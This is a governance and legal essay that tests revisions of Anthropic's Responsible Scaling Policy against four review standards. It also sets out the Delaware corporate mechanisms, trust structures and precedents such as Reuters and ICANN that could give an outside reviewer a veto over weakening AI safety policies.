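The same edit replaced a fixed benchmark with a moving one. Anthropic had estimated that progress averaged about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, so two years of progress meant roughly a thousandfold scaleup. Under version 3.1, Anthropic instead compared the pace of progress with what it would expect at the time without significant help from AI. The edit was more than a clarification because it could make the threshold easier or harder to reach, depending on that expectation.

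Anthropic changed the threshold again in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Under version 3.1, a steady pace of progress could have met the threshold if other sources of progress slowed and AI made up the difference, because the pace could then be double what it would have been without AI. Version 3.4 ruled this out by adding a comparison with the fastest extended progress Anthropic had observed. It also replaced a requirement that the trend "could" lead to greater acceleration with one that it "seems likely to". Anthropic explained that it wanted to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, which a steady pace may not be. Both edits still weaken the policy, because they narrow the cases in which it guarantees an outside review.

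The developer should propose a label for each changed clause, since it knows what it meant to do, and the reviewer should decide whether the label is right. Anthropic's own summaries of its changes show why. In the change log for version 2.0, an entry that begins "Clarified" also records that Anthropic removed a commitment to protect its less dangerous models against distillation attacks, in which someone trains another model on a model's outputs. On its policy page, Anthropic described version 2.1 as minor updates and mentioned a new general commitment to reconsider its thresholds. It disclosed only in the policy's change log that it had dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. Anthropic disclosed both removals and gave reasons, but a reviewer who relied on the summaries would have missed them.

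The reviewer should therefore compare the complete texts, including footnotes and definitions, and publish the label beside a marked-up copy so that employees and outsiders can challenge it. In 2024 an outside reader pointed out in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* that the first version was about "containment", which included the risk of a model copying itself out of the company's control, while the second was only about security. Anthropic's change log did not list this change.

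When the reviewer cannot decide between two labels, it should treat the clause as a weakening. If a mislabelled clause has already taken effect, the old wording should count as having stayed in force. A developer that had relied on the new wording would then be in breach, so it would gain little by calling a weakening a clarification.

### Four possible tests

Under a no-weakening test, the reviewer rejects any revision that reduces a protection. This requires little more than a careful comparison of the old and new texts, so the test is easy to apply and hard to manipulate. But it would stop a developer from replacing a poor safeguard with a better one of a different kind. For example, when Anthropic lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, it said the extra time would produce better evaluations. A reviewer applying this test would have had to reject the change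 even if it agreed with Anthropic's reasoning.

An equivalence test asks whether the revised policy protects at least as well overall as the old one, so a developer may weaken one safeguard if it strengthens another enough to compensate. To apply the test, the reviewer needs threat models, test results and some estimate of how much each safeguard reduces risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that a policy leaves a 2.0 per cent yearly chance of catastrophic misuse through jailbreaks and a 0.1 per cent chance through theft by insiders. A revision that doubles the insider risk raises the total from 2.1 to 2.2 per cent. The developer could offset this by cutting the jailbreak risk to 1.9 per cent. But the reviewer cannot tell whether it has done so if nobody can estimate the jailbreak risk to within half a percentage point.

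The developer knows more than the reviewer about these quantities, and it may offer an easy or vague addition in return for removing a burdensome duty. Small losses can also build up. A reviewer that ignored every increase in risk below 2 per cent could approve ten such revisions in a row and let total risk rise by nearly 22 per cent. It should compare each revision with a fixed earlier version as well as with the latest one.

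The third test comes from the US Supreme Court's decision in *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992). Officials in Suffolk County, Massachusetts, agreed in 1979 to build a new jail with single cells for people awaiting trial. Their agreement was a consent decree, a settlement that a court approves and enforces as an order. The number of detainees exceeded the plans, and in 1989 the sheriff asked to put two people in some of the cells. The lower courts refused under an older standard, which required a "grievous wrong" caused by new and unforeseen conditions. The Supreme Court adopted a more flexible test and sent the case back.

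Under *Rufo*, a party that wants to modify a decree must first show a significant change in the facts or the law. A change in the facts can suffice if it makes the decree substantially more onerous to follow, if unforeseen obstacles make the decree unworkable, or if enforcing the decree unmodified would harm the public interest. The party must then show that its proposal is "suitably tailored" to the change. A party that relies on events it actually anticipated when it agreed to the decree will ordinarily lose. To win, it must meet a heavy burden and show, among other things, that it made a reasonable effort to comply. The court also said that judges should not rewrite a decree merely to lower it to the constitutional minimum.

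A developer applying to change its safety policy would have to show what it knew when it made the promise, what has happened since, and which narrower revisions it considered. This test focuses on the reasons for a change, but the result depends heavily on what the reviewer thinks the developer anticipated. The justices disagreed about this. Justice Stevens, dissenting, thought that by 1985, when the court had already allowed a larger jail, further growth in the number of detainees was foreseeable. A strict reviewer could reject almost any reason an AI developer gave on that ground, since developers expect rapid change, while a lenient one could accept a problem that the developer had caused, for example by hiring too few security staff.

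Some developers will also want to change a promise because it was mistaken from the start. The reviewer could accept new evidence as a change of circumstances if the developer could not reasonably have obtained it earlier. The jail case also differs in that the detainees' lawyers could contest the sheriff's claims. A safety policy has no opposing party, so the reviewer would have to look for contrary evidence itself.

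Under the weakest test, the reviewer checks only whether the developer followed its own amendment procedure and gave reasons. The reviewer needs board papers, dates, the advice of any body the developer had to consult, and the published explanation, but no expertise in weapons or security. However, a developer could weaken any part of its policy as long as it kept good records, and a reviewer might reject a sensible change over a missed formality. The test would also be easy to pass for a developer whose procedure has few requirements.

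### Version 2.2: insiders

In version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised robust controls against "most insider risk" in a footnote to its third-level security standard, ASL-3. The only exclusion was for highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. In version 2.2 (2025), Anthropic promised controls against "basic insider risk", which excluded anyone who had lasting access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. The policy now classed these people as "sophisticated" insiders.

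Because this definition depended on access rather than skill, it excluded even an unskilled thief with the right permissions. The main text still listed internal employees among the attackers the standard had to stop, so only the footnote and the change log showed that the exclusion had grown.

The revision plainly fails the no-weakening test. It passes the equivalence test only if the lost protection was worth almost nothing, because Anthropic added no protection in exchange. Anthropic argued that the weapons scenario it feared involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought a jailbreak was a more likely route to that than theft, and that the few employees capable of theft did not significantly affect the risk. A reviewer would have had reason to doubt that the protection was worth so little, because one employee who stole the weights and posted them online could give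 large numbers of people an unguarded model. Anthropic's point about jailbreaks would also apply to outside thieves, whom the company still had to stop under the standard.

Anthropic had kept the older exclusion in version 2.1, only six weeks earlier, and its change log lists no event in between that would justify a new exclusion under *Rufo*. But the standard was about to apply for the first time. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published the same month, announced Claude Opus 4 as the company's first release under the new protections. A developer that promises a future safeguard knows it will eventually have to provide it, so having to provide it soon is not an unforeseen change. Anthropic might have passed the test if its preparations had revealed an unexpected obstacle and it had excluded only the people to whom the obstacle applied.

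The revision seems to pass the process test. Anthropic published its reasons, and nothing suggests that it departed from its usual route to approval.

### Version 3.3: biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic's policy has one threshold for helping people with basic training make known kinds of weapons and another for helping to develop novel ones. Anthropic redefined the novel-weapons threshold in May 2026. Version 3.1 still had the old wording. The change log lists no changes to this threshold after version 3.3, so the wording in version 3.4 should be the one Anthropic adopted in May.

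Under the old definition, a model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, make and use weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Under the new one, it must be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. With the model's help, a well-resourced team could complete the whole process, from designing an agent to spreading it, without recruiting one of the small number of world-leading specialists it would otherwise need. In footnotes, Anthropic describes the team as having millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs, and suggests there might be hundreds of these specialists. Under the new definition, the harm need only be comparable to that of COVID-19, and the model's effect is compared with a world that has the best AI models of 2023.

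The new threshold is therefore higher in one respect and lower in another, as three imaginary models show:

- A model that significantly helps a team build a weapon far worse than COVID-19, but cannot replace a leading specialist, crosses only the old threshold.
- A model that can replace the specialist, but only for a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19, crosses only the new one.
- A model that can replace the specialist for a far worse weapon crosses both.

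AI models usually become useful assistants before they can replace an expert, so Anthropic will probably reach the new threshold for the worst weapons, and the extra measures tied to it, later than it would have reached the old one.

Version 3.3 fails the no-weakening test because of the substitution requirement. The reviewer could refuse that part while accepting the lower level of harm and the 2023 comparison. It would also have to examine the rule on risk analyses between reports, which Anthropic says it refined in the same version. Version 3.0 required Anthropic to publish a discussion within 30 days of determining that an internal model posed significant extra risks under any of the policy's thresholds. By version 3.4, the equivalent duty covered only risks related to misalignment and automated research, so the risk that an internal model would help with weapons no longer triggered it.

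Whether the old and new definitions are equivalent depends on which models each would cover, and the reviewer can't determine that from the published texts. It could write descriptions of perhaps 20 possible models and ask weapons specialists which definition each model met, without telling them which definition was new. It could then compare their answers with results from trials of how much existing models help with weapons development. The revision would pass if the new definition covered every dangerous model that the old one did, or if it missed some but covered more dangerous ones instead.

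Anthropic's stated reason was that the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern". That describes an improvement in drafting, and the old definition had been in the rewritten policy for only three months. Under *Rufo*, Anthropic would need to show more, for example that its testers had found "significantly help" impossible to measure. The change probably passes the process test, but Anthropic explained it in a single clause. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from a service that tracks companies' terms, reports that Anthropic described the change as a clarification in the Claude Opus 4.8 system card. If so, a reviewer checking whether the reasons matched the edit should have asked for better reasons.

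### Version 3.0: the rewrite

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which made the pause commitment conditional, fails the no-weakening test in many places. Under version 2.2, if Anthropic could not put the required safeguards or adequate interim ones in place, it had to replace the model with a less capable one. If the problem was security, it had to delete the model's weights. It also had to pause training of any comparable or stronger model until the security standard was in place. Version 3.0 contains none of these measures, the harshest of which Anthropic had expected to need only rarely.

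The rewrite also weakened the policy in smaller ways. It removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the weapons thresholds, leaving only chemical and biological ones. It dropped the duty to notify the US government when a model needed more than basic safeguards. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer previously had to share a decision to deploy with the board and the trust before going ahead, but now had to do so promptly after approving a Risk Report.

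To judge equivalence, the reviewer would have to weigh these losses against the new reports, outside reviews and safety goals. It should assume that the developer will follow both the old text and the new one. On that assumption, version 3.0 gives outsiders much more information but restrains the company less, so it probably fails the equivalence test. If the reviewer instead compared how the company would probably behave under each text, it might favour the new one, since GovAI doubted that Anthropic would have kept its old promise. But that approach would make it easier for a developer with a reputation for breaking promises to withdraw them.

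Anthropic has a better case under *Rufo* for *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* than it had for the smaller revisions. The policy notes that language models were essentially chat interfaces in September 2023 and can now browse the web, run code and take several steps on their own. Those changes are real, but they created new risks, so they are a reason for more protection. Anthropic's argument about rivals is weak because it had anticipated careless competitors since the first version, and the new policy says of a careful developer being left behind that "this situation has not yet arisen". The reviewer would have to be very lenient to count something that was foreseen and has not yet happened as a change in circumstances.

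Karnofsky's account of security is more promising. The requirement to resist state-backed attackers may have been unworkable if meeting it would have nearly halted development, as he thought. A tailored revision might have suspended that requirement for a fixed time and kept the rest. It could also have built on a footnote in version 2.2. If Anthropic lowered its safeguards because of a rival, the footnote required it to acknowledge the overall risk and invest significantly in persuading the US government to act. Neither rivals nor the burden of security explains why Anthropic dropped nuclear weapons from the thresholds.

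The process test is more than a formality here. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to publish a new text before any changes took effect and to record any differences in the change log. The announcement and the new policy carry the same date, so the reviewer would need to check whether publication came first. The log entry, one sentence and a link to an explanation, is hard to call a record of the differences. In the same revision, Anthropic relaxed the rule to allow publication on the effective date. The reviewer must apply the procedure in the policy in force before the revision, because otherwise a developer could excuse a breach of its amendment rule by changing that rule in the same amendment.

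### Where the verdicts differ

The verdicts below rest on what Anthropic has published, and confidential evidence could change several of them.

| Test | Version 2.2 | Version 3.3 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weakening | Fails | Fails in part | Fails |
| Equivalence | Fails, unless the lost protection was negligible | Open until someone compares the two definitions on the same models | Probably fails, because it restrains the company less |
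| *Rufo* | Fails: no new event | Fails on the published reason | Partly arguable on security; too broad as a whole |
| Process only | Passes | Probably passes, with thin reasons | Doubtful on the change log and possibly on timing |

The no-weakening test treats a footnote and a rewrite much the same, because it ignores how much a change weakens the policy and why. The process test is easiest on version 2.2, a short edit with a tidy explanation, and hardest on version 3.0, for which Anthropic gave by far the fullest public reasons. *Rufo* comes closest to reversing that order, because only version 3.0 responded to arguably changed circumstances. Version 3.3 might pass only the equivalence test outright, and that test needs the most confidential evidence.

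The reviewer could combine these tests. It could use the no-weakening test to identify the clauses that need justification, and approve the other changes. For each of those clauses, the developer would have to satisfy the process test and also show either that other changes in the same revision make up for the loss, or that circumstances have changed and the revision is tailored to them. This would avoid many of the wrong refusals that the no-weakening test would produce alone, without letting a developer weaken a protection merely by explaining its reasons well.

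Under this sequence, the reviewer would probably have refused version 2.2 as submitted and asked for test data on version 3.3. It could have let Anthropic adopt the reports and outside reviews in version 3.0 immediately, granted a temporary exemption from the hardest security requirement if the evidence supported one, and kept the remaining restrictions in force. If Anthropic had objected that the new policy was a single package, it would have had to explain why it could not publish Risk Reports while keeping, for example, its threshold for nuclear weapons.

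### Protection lost without a revision

A developer can reduce protection without editing its policy, most simply by interpreting it differently. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the judgement of the Responsible Scaling Officer or the CEO prevailed where the text was unintentionally ambiguous, and Anthropic aimed to clarify the point in its next update. In the current version, the officer still makes judgement calls on interpretation, but Anthropic no longer states that aim. For example, the footnote on insiders does not say whether an insider has to work for Anthropic. An officer could decide in an internal memo that the term includes staff at the cloud companies that host Anthropic's models, which would leave many more potential thieves outside the standard.

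Changes to evaluations can have a similar effect. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had replaced the autonomy tasks named in its policy with tasks it believed were stronger tests, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. It also found that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as best-of-N, which counts the best of several attempts.

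Details such as the number of attempts allowed can decide a test's result. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 20 per cent of single attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten. A developer that treats 50 per cent as a warning sign would see one if it measured success over ten attempts, but not if it measured single attempts. In version 2.0 of its policy, Anthropic stopped specifying its evaluations in advance because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. That is a sensible reason, but the company can now change the tests without amending the policy.

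A developer can also put its commitments in more than one document, as Anthropic does with its separate compliance framework for SB 53. thezvi reports an exchange in which Nathan Calvin, a critic, called that framework a weaker alternative with no binding provisions on internal deployment (the use of models inside the company), and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended it as necessary for flexibility. Companies do need some freedom to meet different legal requirements, but a developer could move a duty from a document that regulators can enforce to one they can't. Readers who looked only at the safety policy might even think it had become stronger.

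Goals that the developer describes as non-binding are harder to handle, because parts of the policy depend on them. GovAI explains that, for models that reach the automated research threshold, Anthropic commits to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. The policy summarises these goals, which include comprehensive logging of AI development and ambitious security research, but according to a footnote the summary adds no separate plans. Anthropic can therefore alter what the commitment requires by changing the Roadmap. In April 2026, for example, it replaced a completed goal of launching the security projects with more detailed goals for running them. That looks like progress, but an outside reviewer with power over only the policy could not have objected if the new goals had been easier.

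The Risk Reports give Anthropic similar discretion. Anthropic promises to keep its practices in line with the safeguards a report describes, or to track and report noteworthy changes, generally in a later report. It should also try hard to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk. For its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, it promises to maintain "equally or more robust measures" even if the details change. This is already an equivalence test, but Anthropic itself judges whether it has met it.

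### What the remit must include

To reach these changes, the reviewer's remit would have to cover five things besides the main text:

- Footnotes, definitions, appendices and the amendment rule itself.
- Companion documents that state a commitment or determine what one requires, including compliance frameworks and the relevant Roadmap goals.
- Written interpretations that give the public less protection than the ordinary meaning of the text or the developer's earlier practice.
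- Changes to tests that make the developer less likely to discover a dangerous capability.
- Decisions to use an exception that lowers safeguards, such as OpenAI's clause on competitors.

A developer that moved a commitment to another document, or relabelled it as a goal, would have to treat either change as a revision. The reviewer would check whether the commitment was still as definite and enforceable as before. The developer would also have to keep a dated register of its interpretations of the policy for the reviewer to inspect, because unwritten interpretations are almost impossible to review.

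The reviewer's remit should still exclude ordinary technical work. Anthropic's staff need to repair a faulty test or block a new jailbreak within hours, and requiring the reviewer to approve each step could make models less safe. Developers could add tests and safeguards at any time, and use a new test alongside the old one. They would need approval only to retire the old test or to rely on a more favourable result from the new one. If an attack made a safeguard useless, the developer could replace it at once and show afterwards that the replacement was at least as strong.

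Some documents will be borderline, since almost any engineering plan affects safety a little. The developer and the reviewer could agree on a public list of the documents that the veto covers, and removing a document from the list would count as a weakening. The developer could leave other documents off the list, but it could not then cite them as evidence that its policy meets the minimum content rules.

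## Writing the veto into the company's own constitution

A developer's board could adopt a veto by a simple vote. Anthropic's board, for example, could change "in consultation with" to "with the consent of" in its amendment rule and name an outside reviewer. But in Delaware, the home state of both Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company, a board resolution lasts only until a majority of directors changes it, which they could do at their next meeting. A clause barring repeal without the reviewer's consent would not help, because the board could repeal that clause too.

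The Delaware Supreme Court explained the limit in *Quickturn Design Systems v. Shapiro* (1998). Quickturn's board was resisting a takeover by Mentor Graphics and had a "poison pill", a plan that makes a takeover ruinously expensive unless the directors cancel it. Expecting Mentor to replace them, the directors barred any new board from cancelling the pill in Mentor's favour for six months. The court struck down this rule because it took away a basic part of the new directors' power to manage the company. It held that such a restriction has to be in the certificate of incorporation, or charter, the founding document a company files with the state.

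Boards bind their successors when they sign leases and loans, but in those cases another party can hold the company to its promise. A veto will last only if it is written into the charter or someone else can enforce it.

### A charter clause that moves a board power

Under section 141(a) of the Delaware General Corporation Law, the board manages the company unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise. The charter can give one of the board's powers to another person, who need not be a director or stockholder. A developer's charter could therefore provide that the board may weaken the safety policy only if a named reviewer agrees.

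The statute transfers the board's duties along with its powers, so the reviewer would probably owe the company and its stockholders the same duties of loyalty and care as a director. That could be awkward for a reviewer who thought weakening the safety policy would benefit stockholders financially but endanger everyone else. The charter can protect the reviewer from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Companies rarely give such powers to complete outsiders, so there is little case law on the extent of these duties.

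If the board ignored the clause, a stockholder could ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to declare the revision invalid. A reviewer without stock would have a less certain right to sue.

The clause is also fairly easy to remove. The board proposes a charter amendment and holders of a majority of the voting stock approve it, but the reviewer has no vote. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October for its planned stock market listing, a single Class F share will carry 50.1 per cent of the general vote. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a company organised by the seven co-founders will hold that share, and a majority of the seven will decide how it votes. If only the ordinary amendment rule applied, a board majority and four co-founders could delete the reviewer's power.

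The charter could require a larger vote, such as 85 per cent, and Delaware law would then prevent any smaller vote from repealing that requirement. But stockholders would still decide, and they may all want to weaken the safety policy in the same way.

### A special share

A special share has little or no economic value but lets its holder block named corporate actions. Under section 242(b)(2), a company can't amend its charter to adversely change the powers or special rights of a class of shares unless the holders of that class agree. If the reviewer held the only share in its class, it could block such an amendment alone.

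The Delaware Supreme Court upheld a share of this sort in *Lehrman v. Cohen* (1966). Two families, the Cohens and the Lehrmans, had equal voting power in the supermarket company Giant Food, and each elected two directors. To break ties, they created a single share that could elect a fifth director but earned no dividends, and issued it to the company's lawyer. The lawsuit arose because the lawyer had become Giant's president on a 15-year contract, which one family supported and the other opposed. A special share protects its holder's power but does not keep the holder neutral.

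The holder generally has fewer duties than a director, because stockholders may usually vote as they please. Controlling stockholders are an exception, and a court might treat a reviewer with a strong enough veto as a controlling stockholder. But the Court of Chancery suggested in a 2024 case about Sears Hometown that a controller who votes against a change is much freer than one who uses its votes to impose a change. The reviewer would therefore have little duty to the company's investors, but it would also have no duty to the public unless its own founding documents imposed one.

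The share's holder would be a stockholder, so it could sue in its own name and ask to inspect company records. The main danger is that the company works around the share. In 2024 the Delaware Supreme Court held, in a case about Fox and Snap, that a class gets a separate vote only on changes to rights that specifically belong to its shares, not on every change that leaves its holders worse off. The charter would therefore have to describe the veto in detail as a right of the share.

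A company can also use a merger to get around a veto in its charter. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), Avatex planned to merge into its own subsidiary, Xetava, whose charter gave the preferred stockholders none of their old protections. The stockholders won the right to vote on the merger because Avatex's charter covered changes to their rights "by merger, consolidation or otherwise". Preferred stockholders had lost an earlier case where the charter lacked such words.

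### A contract with a stockholder

Charter amendments need a stockholder vote, so some companies have used contracts instead. Moelis & Company, an investment bank, signed one with its founder, Ken Moelis, just before it went public in 2014. The contract required the board to get his written consent for 18 kinds of decision, such as issuing shares, paying dividends or replacing senior officers. A pension fund that owned stock sued in 2023. In February 2024 the Court of Chancery held that most of these requirements breached section 141(a) because they took too much power from the board. The court noted that the company could have achieved much the same result through its charter.

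The legislature responded within months by adding section 122(18), which took effect in August 2024. A company may now promise a current or prospective stockholder that it will not take certain actions without the consent of a named person or body. The board sets the minimum the company must receive in exchange. Dozens of law professors opposed the amendment, partly because it lets a board give away important powers without asking the other stockholders. Supporters replied that such agreements were already common and investors relied on them.

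The amendment did not apply to the Moelis lawsuit, which was already under way. In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the lower court's judgment because the pension fund had sued too late. It reasoned that because the company could lawfully have put such terms in its charter, the agreement was at most voidable, meaning that a court could cancel it if someone objected in time. The court did not decide whether the agreement had breached section 141(a), but the amendment has largely settled that question for new contracts.

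Under this statute, a developer could promise a stockholder not to weaken its safety policy without the reviewer's consent. The reviewer need not be that stockholder, though it would be safer if it were. A friendly investor could agree with the company to cancel the contract, and a reviewer who was merely named in it might be unable to object. If the reviewer bought a single share and signed the contract itself, it could sue for breach and nobody could end the contract without it. (A reviewer with no stock could still make an ordinary contract, but without the help of section 122(18).)

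A stockholder contract also leaves directors bound by their usual duties when they sign and perform it, so a court could review whether they met those duties. The contract ranks below the charter, and any term that conflicts with the charter is unenforceable. The board and a majority of stockholders might therefore defeat the contract by amending the charter to give the board sole power over the safety policy. To prevent this, the contract should require the reviewer's consent to any such amendment.

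| Instrument | Who holds the veto | Holder's duties | Who can sue | How the company could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | Anyone the board names | Whatever the board specifies | Probably nobody, once the board repeals it | Another board vote |
| Charter clause, section 141(a) | Anyone the charter names | Probably those of a director | Stockholders; the reviewer's own right is uncertain | Board and stockholder vote, without the holder |
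| Special share, section 242(b)(2) | The owner of the share | Few, unless it counts as a controller | The holder and other stockholders | With the holder's consent, or by a merger or transfer the charter fails to cover |
| Stockholder contract, section 122(18) | A person the contract names | Mainly those in the contract | The stockholder who signed, and the reviewer if the contract allows | By agreement of the parties, or possibly by a conflicting charter amendment |

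The special share gives the reviewer the strongest position, and the contract is the quickest to adopt. A developer could sign a contract first and create the share when it next amended its charter.

### What public benefit status adds

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Directors of these for-profit companies must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people their company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's named benefit is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

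Being a public benefit corporation makes it easier for a company's board to accept a veto. Investors in an ordinary company might argue that the directors had given up valuable freedom to protect people outside the company. A public benefit corporation's directors can answer that protecting those people is part of their job.

But outsiders cannot enforce this requirement. Under the statute, directors owe no duty to people merely because the company's conduct affects them or because they have an interest in the public benefit. Only stockholders can sue over how directors balance these interests, and they must together own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth of stock if that is less. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected for Anthropic, 2 per cent would be worth $30 billion, so listing would make lawsuits far easier to bring.

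Such lawsuits would remain hard to win. A director who is informed and has no conflict of interest satisfies the duty as long as some person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve the decision. For example, a reviewer could reject Anthropic's reasons for excluding more insiders in version 2.2 as unconvincing, but a court applying this test would almost certainly accept them.

Stockholders can also vote to abandon public benefit status. Since 2020, this has taken only a simple majority unless the charter requires more. xAI gave up its status as a benefit corporation, the Nevada equivalent, in 2024. The public learned of this more than a year later, when CNBC reported it.

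### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic already has a special share. When it closed its Series C funding round, it amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the company's trust may hold, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust has five trustees, who are meant to have no financial interest in the company. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Under the original design, the number of directors they could elect grew over time, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

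Under the registration statement, the trust can "generally" elect and remove the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board. Class T stock has no vote on other matters put to stockholders as a whole, so it carries no known right to block a revision of the safety policy. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the revised prospectus keeps this division of power between the trust and the founders.

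The trust may also have less control of the board than the word "majority" suggests, because it may be able to fill only three of the seven seats on its own. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust directly elects three directors, and other stockholders elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, who may have a tie-breaking vote, but the board's nominating committee must consent to that director's appointment or removal. The article says the founders are expected to control this committee, and The Standard reported that Anthropic had put its president, Daniela Amodei, on it.

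The earlier structure had a similar gap. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described the board as it stood on 7 October. The trust had the right to fill four of the seven seats, but one of those four had been empty since a director resigned in May. The CEO could generally break a tie. All three of the trust's directors could therefore have voted against a revision and still have lost, because the CEO is one of the two people who propose revisions and would have had the deciding vote.

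The trust also cannot tell its directors how to vote. Like the rest of the board, they owe their duties to the company and its stockholders. The trust cannot dismiss the CEO directly either, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It could replace directors who approved a bad revision, but it would need new directors willing to restore the old text.

The trust can refuse to approve outside reviewers under a power added in April 2026, but that power comes from the safety policy and is not known to be a right of the Class T share. The same is true of its power over Risk Reports that rely heavily on marginal risk. The board could remove both powers in the next version of the policy after consulting the trustees, who could advise against the change but not block it.

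Other documents may give the trust more power. loops reports that Anthropic must notify the trust before taking certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, which gives the trust's directors time to object. It is unclear whether these actions include changing the safety policy. As of early October, Anthropic had published neither the trust agreement nor a "Voting Agreement" that the trust seems to have signed and that might limit its choice of directors.

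The trustees are not fully secure either. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes the lawyers' original account, under which a supermajority of stockholders can amend the trust and its powers. Anthropic confirmed that stockholders can do this without the trustees' consent. The lawyers called it a "failsafe" that protects stockholders. The company and certain groups of long-standing stockholders can also enforce the trust agreement. The post's author wasn't sure what this meant, but it suggests that investors could sue the trustees for exceeding their role, while members of the public could not sue them for neglecting safety.

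The size of the required supermajority is hard to establish. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* examined an older charter that set a threshold of 85 per cent of the voting power, excluding Class T and non-voting preferred stock. That charter also allowed an alternative route through separate votes of the preferred stockholders. Yet the paper tentatively concluded that Class T stock would last until the trust itself chose to convert it. loops likewise found that conversion under the current charter needs the trust's consent, and concluded that any way of dismantling the trust must be in the unpublished agreement.

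Anthropic's listing may have changed who can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees to do so together. That would fit the new Class E stock, which goes to employees other than the co-founders and carries votes only on certain limited matters. Employees might be a better safeguard than outside investors, since many joined because of Anthropic's safety promises. But their careers and savings would also be tied to the company, and a reviewer that the company could remove with their votes would not be fully independent.

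Anthropic could give its Long-Term Benefit Trust a reviewing role by adding to the Class T share a right to veto changes that weaken the company's safety policy. The trustees would then need technical staff and a clear test to apply. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the trust still looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety.

### The OpenAI Foundation's committee

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, now appoints and can remove the directors of the for-profit company that develops the models. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had been investigating the reorganisation plan because they oversee charities. Each agreed not to oppose it after OpenAI made commitments.

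Two of those undertakings bear on safety policies. The first requires the company's directors, on safety and security issues, to consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. This is stricter than the ordinary balancing rule, because the directors may not weigh the mission against profits. If a revision of the Preparedness Framework came before them, they would presumably have to judge it by the mission alone.

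The second concerns the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models. The committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is below the risk thresholds that would normally stop it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board. He is not on the company's board, but he may attend its meetings and see the company's safety information.

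Nothing in these undertakings is known to let the committee refuse a revision, though it could partly offset one. If OpenAI deleted a requirement for outside testing from its framework, the committee could not keep that requirement in force, but it could demand the same testing before a new release. It would first have to notice the deletion, and it would have to repeat the demand for every model. It is less clear that the committee could stop OpenAI from using an unreleased model internally, where some of the promises in a safety policy matter most.

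The committee is also part of OpenAI. When the new structure began, nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, and the undertakings required only that two Foundation directors, including Kolter, be off the company's board within a year. The attorneys general are independent of the company and can enforce its promises to them. But OpenAI agreed to give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant governance changes, not to seek permission before changing its safety framework. Members of the public cannot enforce the undertakings.

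### The Reuters Founders Share

Outsiders have held a veto over Reuters' founding rules for decades. In 1941 its newspaper owners agreed on Trust Principles to protect the news agency's independence. One was that Reuters should never pass into the hands of any one interest, group or faction. When Reuters sold shares to the public in 1984, it issued a single Founders Share to a separate company run by trustees. That share carries enough votes to defeat any attempt by stockholders to alter the protections attached to it. The trustees select new members through a nomination committee that has included judges of the European Court of Human Rights.

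The biggest test came when the Canadian publisher Thomson bought Reuters in a deal completed in 2008. The rules generally barred anyone from holding 15 per cent or more of Reuters, but the Thomson family's company, Woodbridge, would own about 53 per cent of the combined business. The trustees could have objected, but they made an exception for Woodbridge, which promised to support the Trust Principles. The merged company adopted the principles for its whole business.

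The trustees may have been right, since the family was wealthy and had agreed to terms that another buyer might have refused. Still, one interest now had voting control of Reuters, which the first principle had seemed to rule out. The share forced the buyer to negotiate, but what it protected depended on the trustees' judgement. A reviewer of AI safety policies would face similar pressure if a developer offered useful new safeguards in return for permission to drop an old promise.

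### ICANN's Empowered Community

ICANN, the Californian non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names, divides its veto among several bodies. When the US government gave up its oversight role in 2016, users feared that ICANN's board would answer to nobody. The new bylaws created the Empowered Community, an association whose five members represent address registries, national domains, generic domains such as .com, individual internet users, and governments.

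ICANN sorts its bylaws into two kinds. The board can change a standard bylaw unless the Empowered Community rejects the change. It can change a fundamental bylaw, such as those on ICANN's mission or the community's own powers, only if the community approves. Rejection and approval each normally need the support of three members of the community, with no more than one objecting.

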